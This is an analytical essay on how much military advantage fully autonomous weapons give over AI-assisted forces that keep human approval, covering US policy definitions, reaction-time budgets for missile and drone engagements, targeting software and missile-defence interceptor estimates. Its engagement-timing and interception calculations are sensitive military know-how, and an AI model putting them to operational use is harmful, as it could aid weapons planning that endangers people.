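# How Much Military Advantage Fully Autonomous Weapons Give

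## What full autonomy is, and what it has to be compared with

Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used self-steering missiles for decades, and some of their air defences can fire at incoming missiles automatically. They still require human approval for most other attacks, meaning that a person must authorise each attack, or each defined group of attacks, in advance.

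Strategists disagree about how much a force would gain by giving up human approval of attacks. Some expect forces that give it up to beat forces that keep it, mainly because machines react faster than people. Others expect mistakes, enemy tricks and commanders' distrust to cancel most of the gain.

The size of the advantage matters for arms control as well as for war planning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. A state can also make a human-control commitment, a promise in law or policy that people will decide on the use of force. The larger the advantage from dropping human approval, the harder such promises are to keep, because cheating is more likely to be worth the risk and governments that keep their word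 have more reason to doubt that others are doing the same. Senior US defence officials have said that the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

### Where a person can sit in the kill chain

Military planners break an attack into a kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. Suppose a drone is searching a road for armoured vehicles. Its camera picks up a shape under some trees. Software, or a person watching the video, identifies the shape as a vehicle, and then as an enemy vehicle, while the drone keeps it in view. A person or the software then decides to attack it. The drone dives, and a second drone films the target to check whether it was destroyed. Software can now attempt all of these steps, though it does some much better than others.

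People can control an attack at different points. Before launch, a commander sets the stretch of road, the hours and the kind of target. Once the drone has found a target, an operator can look at the picture and approve or reject the strike. This is human approval, and the seconds or minutes it adds to the chain are the approval time. If the operator instead lets the drone choose and dive but stays ready to abort, the drone is a supervised weapon. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody does anything after launch. A commander has still decided to send it, but that decision covers any enemy vehicle on that road that afternoon, which is much broader than an operator's approval of a strike on one particular vehicle.

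### What the US directive permits

Most people in this debate start from the wording in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a first version from 2012. The directive's categories correspond fairly well to the points in the kill chain where a person can be involved.

| Level of control | What the person does | Term in the directive | Common phrase |
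|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Authorises each attack, or each defined group of attacks, beforehand | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Human in the loop |
| Supervised weapon | Watches and can stop an attack | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Human on the loop |
| Fully autonomous weapon | Nothing after activation | Autonomous weapon system | Human out of the loop |

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes supervised weapons, because they select the target even if an operator can stop the attack. The 2012 definition used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new definition omits "human", but also that the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change made little difference.

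A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security commentary, gives an example where this rule is hard to apply. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the original approval still covers what they do.

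The Department of Defense directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". The US government said in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. The Congressional Research Service reads the rule as requiring a person to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander can make those decisions before launch, so a fully autonomous weapon can meet the standard.

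What the directive adds is a procedure. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different three must approve them again before the weapons enter service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in "cases of urgent military need". Some weapons skip this senior review altogether, among them supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. (These are the rules as they stood in 2023; the White House ordered a revision in 2026.)

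The definition is also very broad. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call it the "standard view" because the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use much the same one, and they point out that it covers missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar signals, and even landmines. The Pentagon had to exclude mines from its directive by name. The definition also covers the air defences with an automatic mode that navies have had since at least the 1980s, so many forces already have whatever advantage full autonomy gives against incoming missiles. The open question is how much more they would gain by using it for attacks that a person still has to approve.

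### Steering and choosing

The software in an "AI drone" may help it move, choose what to attack, or both, and news reports tend not to distinguish the two. Moving includes flying a route, avoiding obstacles, finding the way without satellite navigation, and terminal guidance, in which software steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target already chosen, usually by a person. A weapon can do all of this very well without choosing its target, and software removes the human decision only when it makes that choice.

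Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in which quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, is easy to mistake for a fully autonomous attack. According to Just Security, each drone carried enough AI to adjust its path after losing the pilot's radio signal, identify and rank targets with its onboard vision software, and detonate by itself on impact. But operators had selected the final target groups by hand on their screens, which made the strike semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. It is therefore evidence of what good AI can do for a force that keeps human approval, and doesn't prove that removing people wins battles. Only the drones' ranking of targets within an approved group came close to full autonomy.

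The Russian V2U, by contrast, can reportedly pick and attack targets with no operator involved. Russia deployed it in February 2025, according to Just Security, and Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target.

Whether a weapon is fully autonomous, supervised, or dependent on human approval often depends on its settings and its operator's orders as well as its hardware. The American company Anduril builds a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that a person supervises it. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that when the Altius finds a possible target, the operator still makes the final call.

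### The case that removing people wins

The belief in a large advantage goes back to the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, a fighter pilot who described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which soldiers call the OODA loop. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than the opponent keeps changing the situation that the opponent is still trying to understand. Military planners later applied the idea to whole armies. In 1999 The Christian Science Monitor quoted a scholar on the US military's belief that completing the loop faster than the enemy would effectively paralyse him.

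AI gives that belief a new and more extreme form. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese military writing on AI, Kania (2017) reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions to keep up. Her source was a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, who wrote that the human brain "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines" (translation quoted in Scharre, *Hyperwar*).

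The phrase has since spread more widely than the evidence for it justifies. Chen was speculating about the future. Kania also warned that the Chinese military had no formal AI strategy at the time and that its writers tended towards "perhaps irrational enthusiasm". In her summary, people keep the final authority after the singularity but stop taking part in each decision, which is closer to supervision than to full autonomy.

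The American counterpart is "hyperwar". John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, used the word in 2017 for conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from Boyd's loop, as the American Security Project quotes them. They wrote that machines would plan, execute and adapt, while people supplied "broad, high-level inputs". Allen sat on SparkCognition's board, so both men had a commercial interest in the subject.

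Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the US would respond if its rivals "go to Terminators" and "their decisions are bad, but they're faster". Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, repeated the question in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He described the danger as an arms race in speed, in which a military might automate against its own better judgment to keep up.

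In *Letting Go of the Loop*, Heins (2018), an Air Force major at the US Naval War College, accepts the argument that once an adversary, probably a weaker one, automates killing to act faster than American forces can decide and respond, the United States has "no choice" but to do the same or risk losing the engagement.

Put together, the strong claim rests on four premises:

1. Faster decisions win fights.
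2. Human approval is what slows decisions down.
3. Machines decide well enough to do without it.
4. Rivals will remove humans, so a force that keeps them will fall behind.

The argument's supporters do not agree on all four premises. Work drops the one about quality, since the Terminators in his question decide badly and still cause trouble. His version is therefore harder to answer with evidence of machine error, but it depends heavily on speed.

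The premise about speed is weaker than it looks, partly because Boyd's own work emphasizes orientation, the step in which people use experience, emotion and rules of thumb to make sense of what they see (Johnson 2022). A force that misreads the battlefield makes its mistakes sooner if it goes through the loop faster. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano 2026) likewise describes the advantage that soldiers have traditionally drawn from the loop as acting "more skillfully and rapidly" than the enemy, which includes skill as well as speed.

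Allen and Husain themselves weaken the premise that human approval is the bottleneck. In a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, they wrote that autonomous weapons alone do not define hyperwar. They attributed its speed in almost equal parts to AI that analyses intelligence and AI that helps commanders decide, and they expected AI to accelerate the chain from detection to action immeasurably even where people control the weapons. If they are right, a force can get much of what hyperwar offers without giving up human approval.

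Rivals need only believe the other premises. A government that expects its opponent to automate may automate first, whether or not the machines turn out to work well.

### The comparison that isolates the human

Most claims about the power of autonomous weapons compare a force that uses AI heavily with one that uses none. The gap between them is probably large, but it is a poor measure of the effect of removing human approval. The fair comparison is between a fully autonomous force and an otherwise identical one, with the same sensors, software and weapons, in which a person approves the attacks. The marginal advantage of full autonomy is what a force gains by removing that approval.

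Some invented numbers show the difference. Say a force without AI destroys 20 targets a day. With good AI and human approval it destroys 50, and with the same AI and no approval it destroys 55. Compare the first force with the last and autonomy seems to be worth 35 targets a day. But 30 of those come from the AI, and a government can have them without giving up anything. Removing the human adds 5. If V stands for the fighting value of a force, the general form is:

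V(AI, no approval) − V(no AI, approval) = [V(AI, no approval) − V(AI, approval)] + [V(AI, approval) − V(no AI, approval)]

The first bracket on the right is the marginal advantage. It can be negative if operators prevent more harm by stopping mistakes than their approval time causes through missed chances.

Scharre has argued for years that a mixed force of people and machines is the strongest competitor to full autonomy. *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (Scharre, 2015) borrowed the idea of the "centaur" from a form of chess in which people and computers play as a team, and his longer 2016 article called the choice between humans and automation a false one. According to a passage quoted in *Conscientious Centaurs*, a well-built team combines the "precision and reliability of automation" with the robustness and flexibility of human intelligence. Robert Work also favoured this approach, and a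 speech in which he made human-machine teaming a centrepiece of Pentagon strategy prompted Scharre's 2015 note.

Economics gives another reason to keep a person involved in decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divided a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and matched these to the steps of Boyd's loop. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under the trees is a tank. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, such as whether destroying the tank justifies the danger to the farmhouse beside it. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which raises the value of the judgment and data used with it, much as a fall in the price of bread raises demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, extended the argument, concluding that greater reliance on AI will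 make people more important in war.

They also expect full automation where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in logistics. Where the goal is clear but the data are poor, they consider automation risky. For example, a weapon might misread what it sees and fire on civilians or friendly troops. Where data are plentiful but the judgment is hard, as in intelligence work, they want people and machines to work together. They add that poor data and hard judgment are the conditions most likely in military operations.

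This weakens the strong claim but doesn't refute it. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that one judgment can cover many cases when people can specify in advance the conditions for acting. A captain makes this kind of judgment when switching a ship's missile defence to automatic. The argument for keeping human approval is weakest in such cases, and it gets stronger as targets become harder to distinguish from their surroundings.

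It also relies on a view of AI as a prediction tool, and AI has advanced since then. Luisa Rodriguez pressed Scharre on this in an interview for 80,000 Hours, saying that current language models seem able to take in context and stakes, and that developers can train them to be cautious. Earlier in the interview, Scharre had answered a similar worry with an example from crisis management. A commander can tell a soldier to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and trust the soldier to work out what that means in the moment. Scharre was not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, but allowed that "maybe they will".

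Scharre also concedes that as machines improve, the centaur partnership "may no longer work" and people may become shepherds who oversee machines more expert than they are. He thinks that war beyond human control is unlikely in the near or even the middle term. In *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023), Sparrow and Henschke argue that the mixed teams of the future will more likely have the AI in command and the humans under it. A person might then still press the approval button, but the machine would be making the judgment that is supposed to justify the time approval takes.

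The marginal advantage is therefore likely to differ from task to task and to change as AI improves, so it has to be estimated part by part. Heins names the gains that most advocates have in mind: decision speed, independence, and the ability to mass combat power cheaply. Removing the need for human approval saves time, lets a force keep attacking when jamming has cut the radio link to the operator, and lets it use more weapons at once. Analysts then have to subtract the losses from machine error and enemy deception, and allow for commanders' reluctance to use weapons they do not trust and the danger that automated forces on two sides provoke each other. A government thinking about secretly breaking a human-control commitment would weigh the remaining advantage against the risk of getting caught.

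## How many seconds human approval costs, and when they matter

Advocates of full autonomy usually mention speed first. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), an article from a Washington think tank, the comparison is with stock trading, where microseconds can be worth millions of dollars. But share prices can change in microseconds, while missiles and aircraft need seconds, minutes or hours to get anywhere. Ten seconds of human approval can therefore lose one fight and make no difference to another. An analyst can estimate which by drawing up a time budget:

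time available = (detection distance ÷ closing speed) − time needed to track the target and fire

Human approval has to fit into what is left. The larger the share it takes, the more a force gains by removing it.

### A missile just above the waves

Anti-ship missiles that skim the sea are the standard example, because they give the defender so little warning. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship cannot see a low missile until it comes over the horizon. With both heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which that happens is roughly

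4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

The factor 4.12 allows for air bending radar waves slightly downwards. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, the formula gives about 28 kilometres. A missile at 680 metres per second, twice the speed of sound, covers that distance in 41 seconds. A slower one at 270 metres per second takes 102 seconds. A ten-second approval takes about a quarter of that time in the fast case and a tenth in the slow one. If the ship also needs eight seconds to track the missile and launch an interceptor, approval takes 31% and 11% of the time left after those eight seconds.

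In those ten seconds, the crew loses the chance to shoot again. Suppose that interceptors average 1,000 metres per second, that the crew needs three seconds after each miss to see the result and fire another, that nothing can be hit closer than 1.5 kilometres, and that one approval covers the whole engagement. These figures are invented but plausible.

| Missile speed | Approval time | Where the interceptors meet the missile | Tries |
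|---|---|---|---|
| 680 m/s | None | 13, 7 and 3 km from the ship | 3 |
| 680 m/s | 10 seconds | 9 and 4 km from the ship | 2 |
| 270 m/s | None | From 20 km down to 2.5 km | 7 |
| 270 m/s | 10 seconds | From 18 km down to 2 km | 7 |

If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, independently of the others, about 3 in 100 fast missiles get through three tries and 9 in 100 get through two. Waiting for approval therefore triples the number of hits on the ship. Against the slow missile, it doesn't reduce the number of tries. Approval time matters only when it is long enough to remove a whole try. With these figures, a crew that trained to decide two seconds sooner, in eight seconds, would keep all three tries against the fast missile and get back everything that full autonomy offers here.

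A navy has other ways to find those seconds. The officer can start deciding while the software is still refining the track, in which case only the part of the decision that outlasts the tracking delays the shot. Or the navy can look from higher up. For a radar aircraft at 8,000 metres, the same formula puts the horizon at about 378 kilometres, which the fast missile needs more than nine minutes to cross. Ten seconds is then 2% of the total. (That is only the geometric limit. Picking out a small missile against the waves at such a distance is much harder, and the ship needs a data link to use what the aircraft sees.)

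### What removing one step can save

If an air strike takes 20 minutes from finding a target to hitting it, and an officer spends 30 seconds of that on approval, replacing the officer with a machine can save at most 2.5% of the time. This limit holds however fast the machine is, because removing a step can't save more than the time that step takes. It may save less if the aircraft is still flying towards the target while the officer decides.

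Even a short delay can let some targets escape. A mobile launcher may fire and drive into a tunnel two minutes later. If an armed drone is already overhead, a 30-second approval uses a quarter of that time. The officer could shorten the delay by approving the attack in advance, but only once scouts have reported the launcher.

A defender has to respond within the time the attacker leaves. An attacker going after a bridge or an airfield can usually choose when to start, and so can get approval before the first aircraft takes off. The delay from human approval therefore matters most in defence against fast weapons, and in attacks on targets that appear without warning and soon vanish.

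### Where machines already fire by themselves

Armed forces reached this conclusion about close-in defence decades ago. The Phalanx, which the US Navy has carried since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that can search for targets, track them, fire and check the result automatically. Its effective range is roughly 1.5 kilometres, which the fast missile from the example crosses in 2.2 seconds. That is too little time for anyone to look at a screen, understand it and decide.

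The Aegis combat system on American cruisers and destroyers works at longer range and gives the crew more choice. Officers can approve every launch themselves, or they can set rules in advance for a threat's speed, height, direction and distance and let the system fire at whatever fits. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Residents of Sderot, near Gaza, get about 15 seconds' warning of a rocket, and residents of Tel Aviv about 90, so a ten-second approval would take up two thirds of the warning time in Sderot and a ninth in Tel Aviv. Published accounts differ on how often Iron Dome's crews authorise launches themselves.

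People supervise these weapons instead of approving every shot because approval would defeat the weapons' purpose, and because the decision to fire is fairly easy. Something flying low and fast straight at a warship is very probably a missile. Shooting at it is unlikely to kill a bystander, and the ship may be lost if the weapon doesn't fire. The supervisor can stop the system before it fires at the next object, but often not before it fires at the first. This is a weak safeguard, as became clear when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

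Scharre told 80,000 Hours that forces have had these automatic modes for a long time but have not widely used them in conflict. A weapon also saves no time when its automatic mode is off. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was in standby mode.

So letting machines fire without human approval adds a large advantage in close-in defence, but proposed limits tend to exempt that use. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks people. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. Five seconds is 12% of the ship's 41 seconds and 0.4% of the 20-minute strike. With that exemption, the rule would slow most forces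 very little.

### Dogfights and drone races

Software has beaten expert pilots in contests, and people who expect machines to win wars on reaction time often cite these results. The contests all tested how well a machine controls an aircraft, not whether it can choose a target.

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had trained software to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat with guns. The program from Heron Systems, a small American company, won the tournament and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It was very good at head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. It also received exact data on its opponent's position and movement, which a real pilot has to work out by eye and radar. It never had to tell friend from enemy, because the only other aircraft in the simulation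 was its opponent.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved the work into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. They made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In the last month, the software flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with the two jets passing within about 600 metres of each other. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the fights. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A during another round of mock dogfights. The 2023 dogfights are evidence that the software can fly safely in close combat, but DARPA did not publish who won, so they provide little evidence of how much better it is than a pilot.

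Drone racing gives the cleanest measurements. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes races between a small autonomous quadcopter called Swift and three champion pilots on a seven-gate course. Swift used only its own camera and motion sensors. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. Its delay between sensing and acting was about 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots. Crashes caused most of its defeats, and the paper warns that a change in lighting could make it fail. In April 2025 a drone built by Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones, then beat three former world champions in a knockout contest. It carried a single forward-facing camera and reached almost 96 kilometres an hour. As in the Swift races, the organisers had set the course in advance.

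Saving 180 milliseconds matters in a race because the delay recurs with every correction the pilot makes, many times a lap, whereas an attack is approved only once. A force that keeps human approval can let the same software do all the flying, and an officer can clear it to attack a particular aircraft before the dogfight begins.

The same goes for physical limits. In the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, Ved Shinde cites Scharre's account of software flying simulated F-16s through manoeuvres that no pilot's body could withstand. A force gets that benefit by taking the pilot out of the cockpit, and keeps it even if an officer on the ground approves the target.

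The contests would matter more in a fight among dozens of aircraft, where the best target may change every few seconds. Approving each change would be slow, so the officer might have to authorise attacks on the whole enemy formation at once. Nobody tested such blanket approval in these trials. It would depend on telling friend from foe in a crowded sky, which is harder than flying well against a single known opponent.

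### Faster planning with a person still approving

The best evidence on speed in large campaigns comes from software that keeps human approval in place. Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, gathers video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer vision puts a yellow box around a possible target. An analyst checks the label, and the software then uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and missiles that could attack the target. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result.

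In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began in February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this was ten times what was possible before Maven existed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

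Most of the time saved was on clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that people had moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. If the bottleneck was copying information between systems, removing the officer who approved the strike would have saved almost no time.

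These figures are rough. An exercise is easier than an invasion, and 1,000 strikes in a day also require enough aircraft and missiles. Many targets on the first day of an air war are fixed sites that planners can review long beforehand, so the pace of strikes shows little about how approval works under time pressure. Still, a tenfold gain with people in the chain is hard to reconcile with the premise that human approval is what slows a force down.

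In a series of US Air Force experiments in 2025 called DASH, software proposed ways of attacking a target while human crews worked on the same problem. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer, said in September 2025 that the software had produced its plans in about eight seconds and the crews theirs in about 16 minutes. The software also offered more options, but not all of them were workable. Someone had to find the bad ones, and this checking takes up a much larger share of the total time when planning takes eight seconds than when it takes 16 minutes.

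The best argument that approval will become the bottleneck later, even if it was not one before, is that AI could shorten all the other steps. In the 20-minute strike, approval took 30 seconds, or 2.5% of the total. If AI made everything else ten times faster, the other steps would take just under two minutes, and approval would make up 20% of the total. CSIS also quotes an unnamed official from the agency that handles the Pentagon's satellite imagery, who said that language models add a further fivefold gain in targeting speed. If that gain applied to all the other steps, they would take 23 seconds. Approval would then be 56% of the total, and removing it would more than halve the time.

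But software can't shorten a weapon's flight in that way. If eight of the original 20 minutes are flight time, the fully accelerated strike still lasts almost nine minutes, and approval takes 6% of it. A Tomahawk cruise missile needs more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres. Approval becomes the bottleneck mainly when the weapon is already close to the target, as with a drone circling over a road, or when so many targets arrive together that they have to wait for an officer to review them.

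Approval may also have stayed quick because it is superficial. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab had already raised doubts about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. ARI likewise fears that an operator without a few seconds to think will become a rubber stamp.

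If a serious five-minute review replaces the 30-second one, it takes up about 20% of the time in the original chain. Once AI has cut the other steps to a total of 23 seconds, the review takes up 93%. The speed a force would gain from full autonomy therefore depends a good deal on whether its current approvals are quick or careful.

Careful human approval may also become harder to preserve as software takes over more of the work. Bondar and Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat targeting software itself as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and order attacks without an operator. Removing human approval from a system like Maven could only require letting the software send the order that a user now sends. But they note that Maven is built for intelligence and targeting and cannot yet direct thousands of drones in real time.

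### Cyber operations

A cyberattack can leave almost no time for human approval, because no weapon has to travel physically to the target. NotPetya, the destructive program that Russian military hackers released in June 2017, took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*. A ten-second approval would have taken more than a fifth of that time, and a one-minute approval would have come too late. Defensive software has therefore blocked suspicious traffic automatically for years, and a wrong decision usually means a lost connection.

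Attackers are under less time pressure. Breaking into a well-defended network has often taken weeks of preparation, so a commander can approve the final step without rushing. As AI shortens the preparation, approval will take up a larger share of the total time, as in strike planning. Even then, the attacker normally decides when to begin. Full autonomy would help most against a defender who is changing passwords and closing gaps during the attack, because each pause for approval gives the defender time to close another gap.

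### The missile-defence argument

In 2026 the Pentagon cited the short time available for human approval while pressing the AI company Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the demand with an example from Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would put some of its weapons in space. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael said that the United States might have only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and that a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes". He argued that an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space against something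 that was attacking.

Michael also told Pirate Wires that it would be impractical to station people in orbit to find and shoot the missile in time. This argument is weak because an officer on the ground can send a radio signal to a satellite in low orbit in a few thousandths of a second. The argument about judgment is stronger, because if people cannot tell a warhead from a decoy on a screen, their approval adds little but delay. About six months earlier, Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, had already argued that the shield's command system must make its decisions without human input (Sherman 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

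Anthropic replied that it had never stood in the way of missile defence. The two sides gave conflicting accounts of a conversation about a hypothetical attack. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested the military could call the company. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and said every draft of the contract had allowed missile defence. Michael's own account largely supports the spokesman's statement. Michael said Anthropic offered an exception for the hypersonic missile and then another for drone swarms, but the Pentagon decided that it could not work by exceptions because it could not foresee 20 years of uses. Anthropic still objected that today's leading AI systems are not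 reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons in general.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates how waiting for approval would affect a missile defence. It examines interceptors in orbit that would hit North Korean missiles while their engines were still burning, before they could release decoys. The report assumes that the defence could work out where to shoot 65 seconds after the launch of a liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and would have to hit the missile by 285 seconds. For the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns out sooner, the times are 45 and 165 seconds. Interceptors in orbit keep moving, so a defence needs many of them to have one within reach at any moment. The report calculates how many it would need with no time for a decision and with 30 seconds.

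| Missiles launched together | No decision time | 30 seconds to decide | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 | 25% |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 | 38% |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 | 38% |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 | 125% |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 | 125% |

Thirty seconds is 14% of the interceptor's flying time against the liquid-fuelled missile and 25% against the solid-fuelled one, but the number of interceptors needed rises much more steeply. An interceptor with less time to fly can't reach as far, and the area it can guard shrinks roughly with the square of that distance. At the unit costs in the study, the extra 1,500 interceptors against ten Hwasong-15s would cost some $30 billion to $50 billion, though cheaper rockets could bring that down a lot. For that money, officers would get half a minute to check whether the launch was real, whether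 it was a trick, and what kind of missile it was. Space War's *Missile Defense Strategy Not Feasible Warns American Physical Society Study* reports that a 2003 study by the same society had already found that a defence might have to fire before knowing whether a rocket was an attack or a space mission.

A country that gave up human approval could defend against the same solid-fuelled missiles with fewer than half as many interceptors, which is the largest marginal advantage in any of these examples.

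Even with the officer removed, the defence might not work. Two MIT physicists estimate in *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, 2026) that stopping a full Russian or Chinese attack would require hundreds of thousands of satellites, and they expect those countries to shorten their missiles' burn times if the United States builds such a system. Basing the interceptors on ships or drones does not solve the problem. The American Physical Society found no position at sea from which its model interceptors could stop a Hwasong-18 bound for Boston from the northern launch sites it examined, even with no decision time.

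Later in a missile's flight, time is no longer the main difficulty. A warhead from North Korea coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and a 30-second approval takes at most 2.5% of that. The physicists at MIT say the obstacle there is decoys, which follow the same path as the warhead and which neither ground-based nor orbiting systems can tell apart from it. AI that could tell them apart would be extremely valuable, but it would be just as valuable to a force that required an officer's approval before firing.

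AI could also give people more time. The physical society considers it possible that better sensors and machine learning could let the defence predict a missile's path sooner, but has not quantified the gain. A government could use the saved seconds to make a decision, or it could settle for having a person supervise the system rather than approve its actions. Dan Wald of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton described this second option in Defense One (2025) as moving the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

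The Pentagon seems to be planning to switch between these arrangements. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat speeds up. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and agree that a large attack would leave no time for a human decision on each shot. They worry about who decides that the threat has sped up, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change. They want the government to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel has done for its automatic rocket warnings.

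Some approval delays come from unclear authority, which faster software cannot fix. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not determine their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. The wait for approval lasted more than two weeks, and clearer orders to the officers on the spot would have eliminated nearly all of it.

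The orbital shield does not exist yet. Golden Dome's first large-scale tests checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), and companies have until 2028 to build prototype interceptors. Michael also wants greater autonomy for armed drone swarms and underwater vehicles, to keep up with China. The 90-second missile example is poor support for that because it involves a defender who cannot choose when the fight begins, while a commander sending out a swarm to attack usually can.

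## What autonomy adds when the radio link is jammed

Jamming is radio interference that cuts the link between a weapon and its operator or blocks satellite navigation. It is an everyday problem along the front in Ukraine. Outside missile defence, jamming is a stronger reason for full autonomy than speed is, because an officer who has lost contact with a drone can't approve an attack on any target it finds.

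### How a jammer brings down a piloted drone

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, quadcopters that a pilot steers while watching the drone's camera feed through goggles. The video and the pilot's commands both travel by radio. A jammer floods the frequencies they use with noise until the commands can't get through. A basic FPV drone can't hover or navigate on its own, so it usually crashes.

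Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of the distance, which favours whichever transmitter is closer to the drone. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away and a jammer of the same power is 200 metres away, the jammer is 50 times closer, so its signal is about 50² = 2,500 times stronger when it reaches the drone. This is why a small portable jammer can protect a vehicle. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers, puts the radius of the protected area at 200 to 300 metres. Russia also has larger jammers that cover much wider areas, and long-range drones have to cross a belt of them about 60 kilometres wide along the border.

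Hills and buildings also block radio, so a pilot several kilometres away often loses the link as the drone drops towards its target, even with no jammer nearby.

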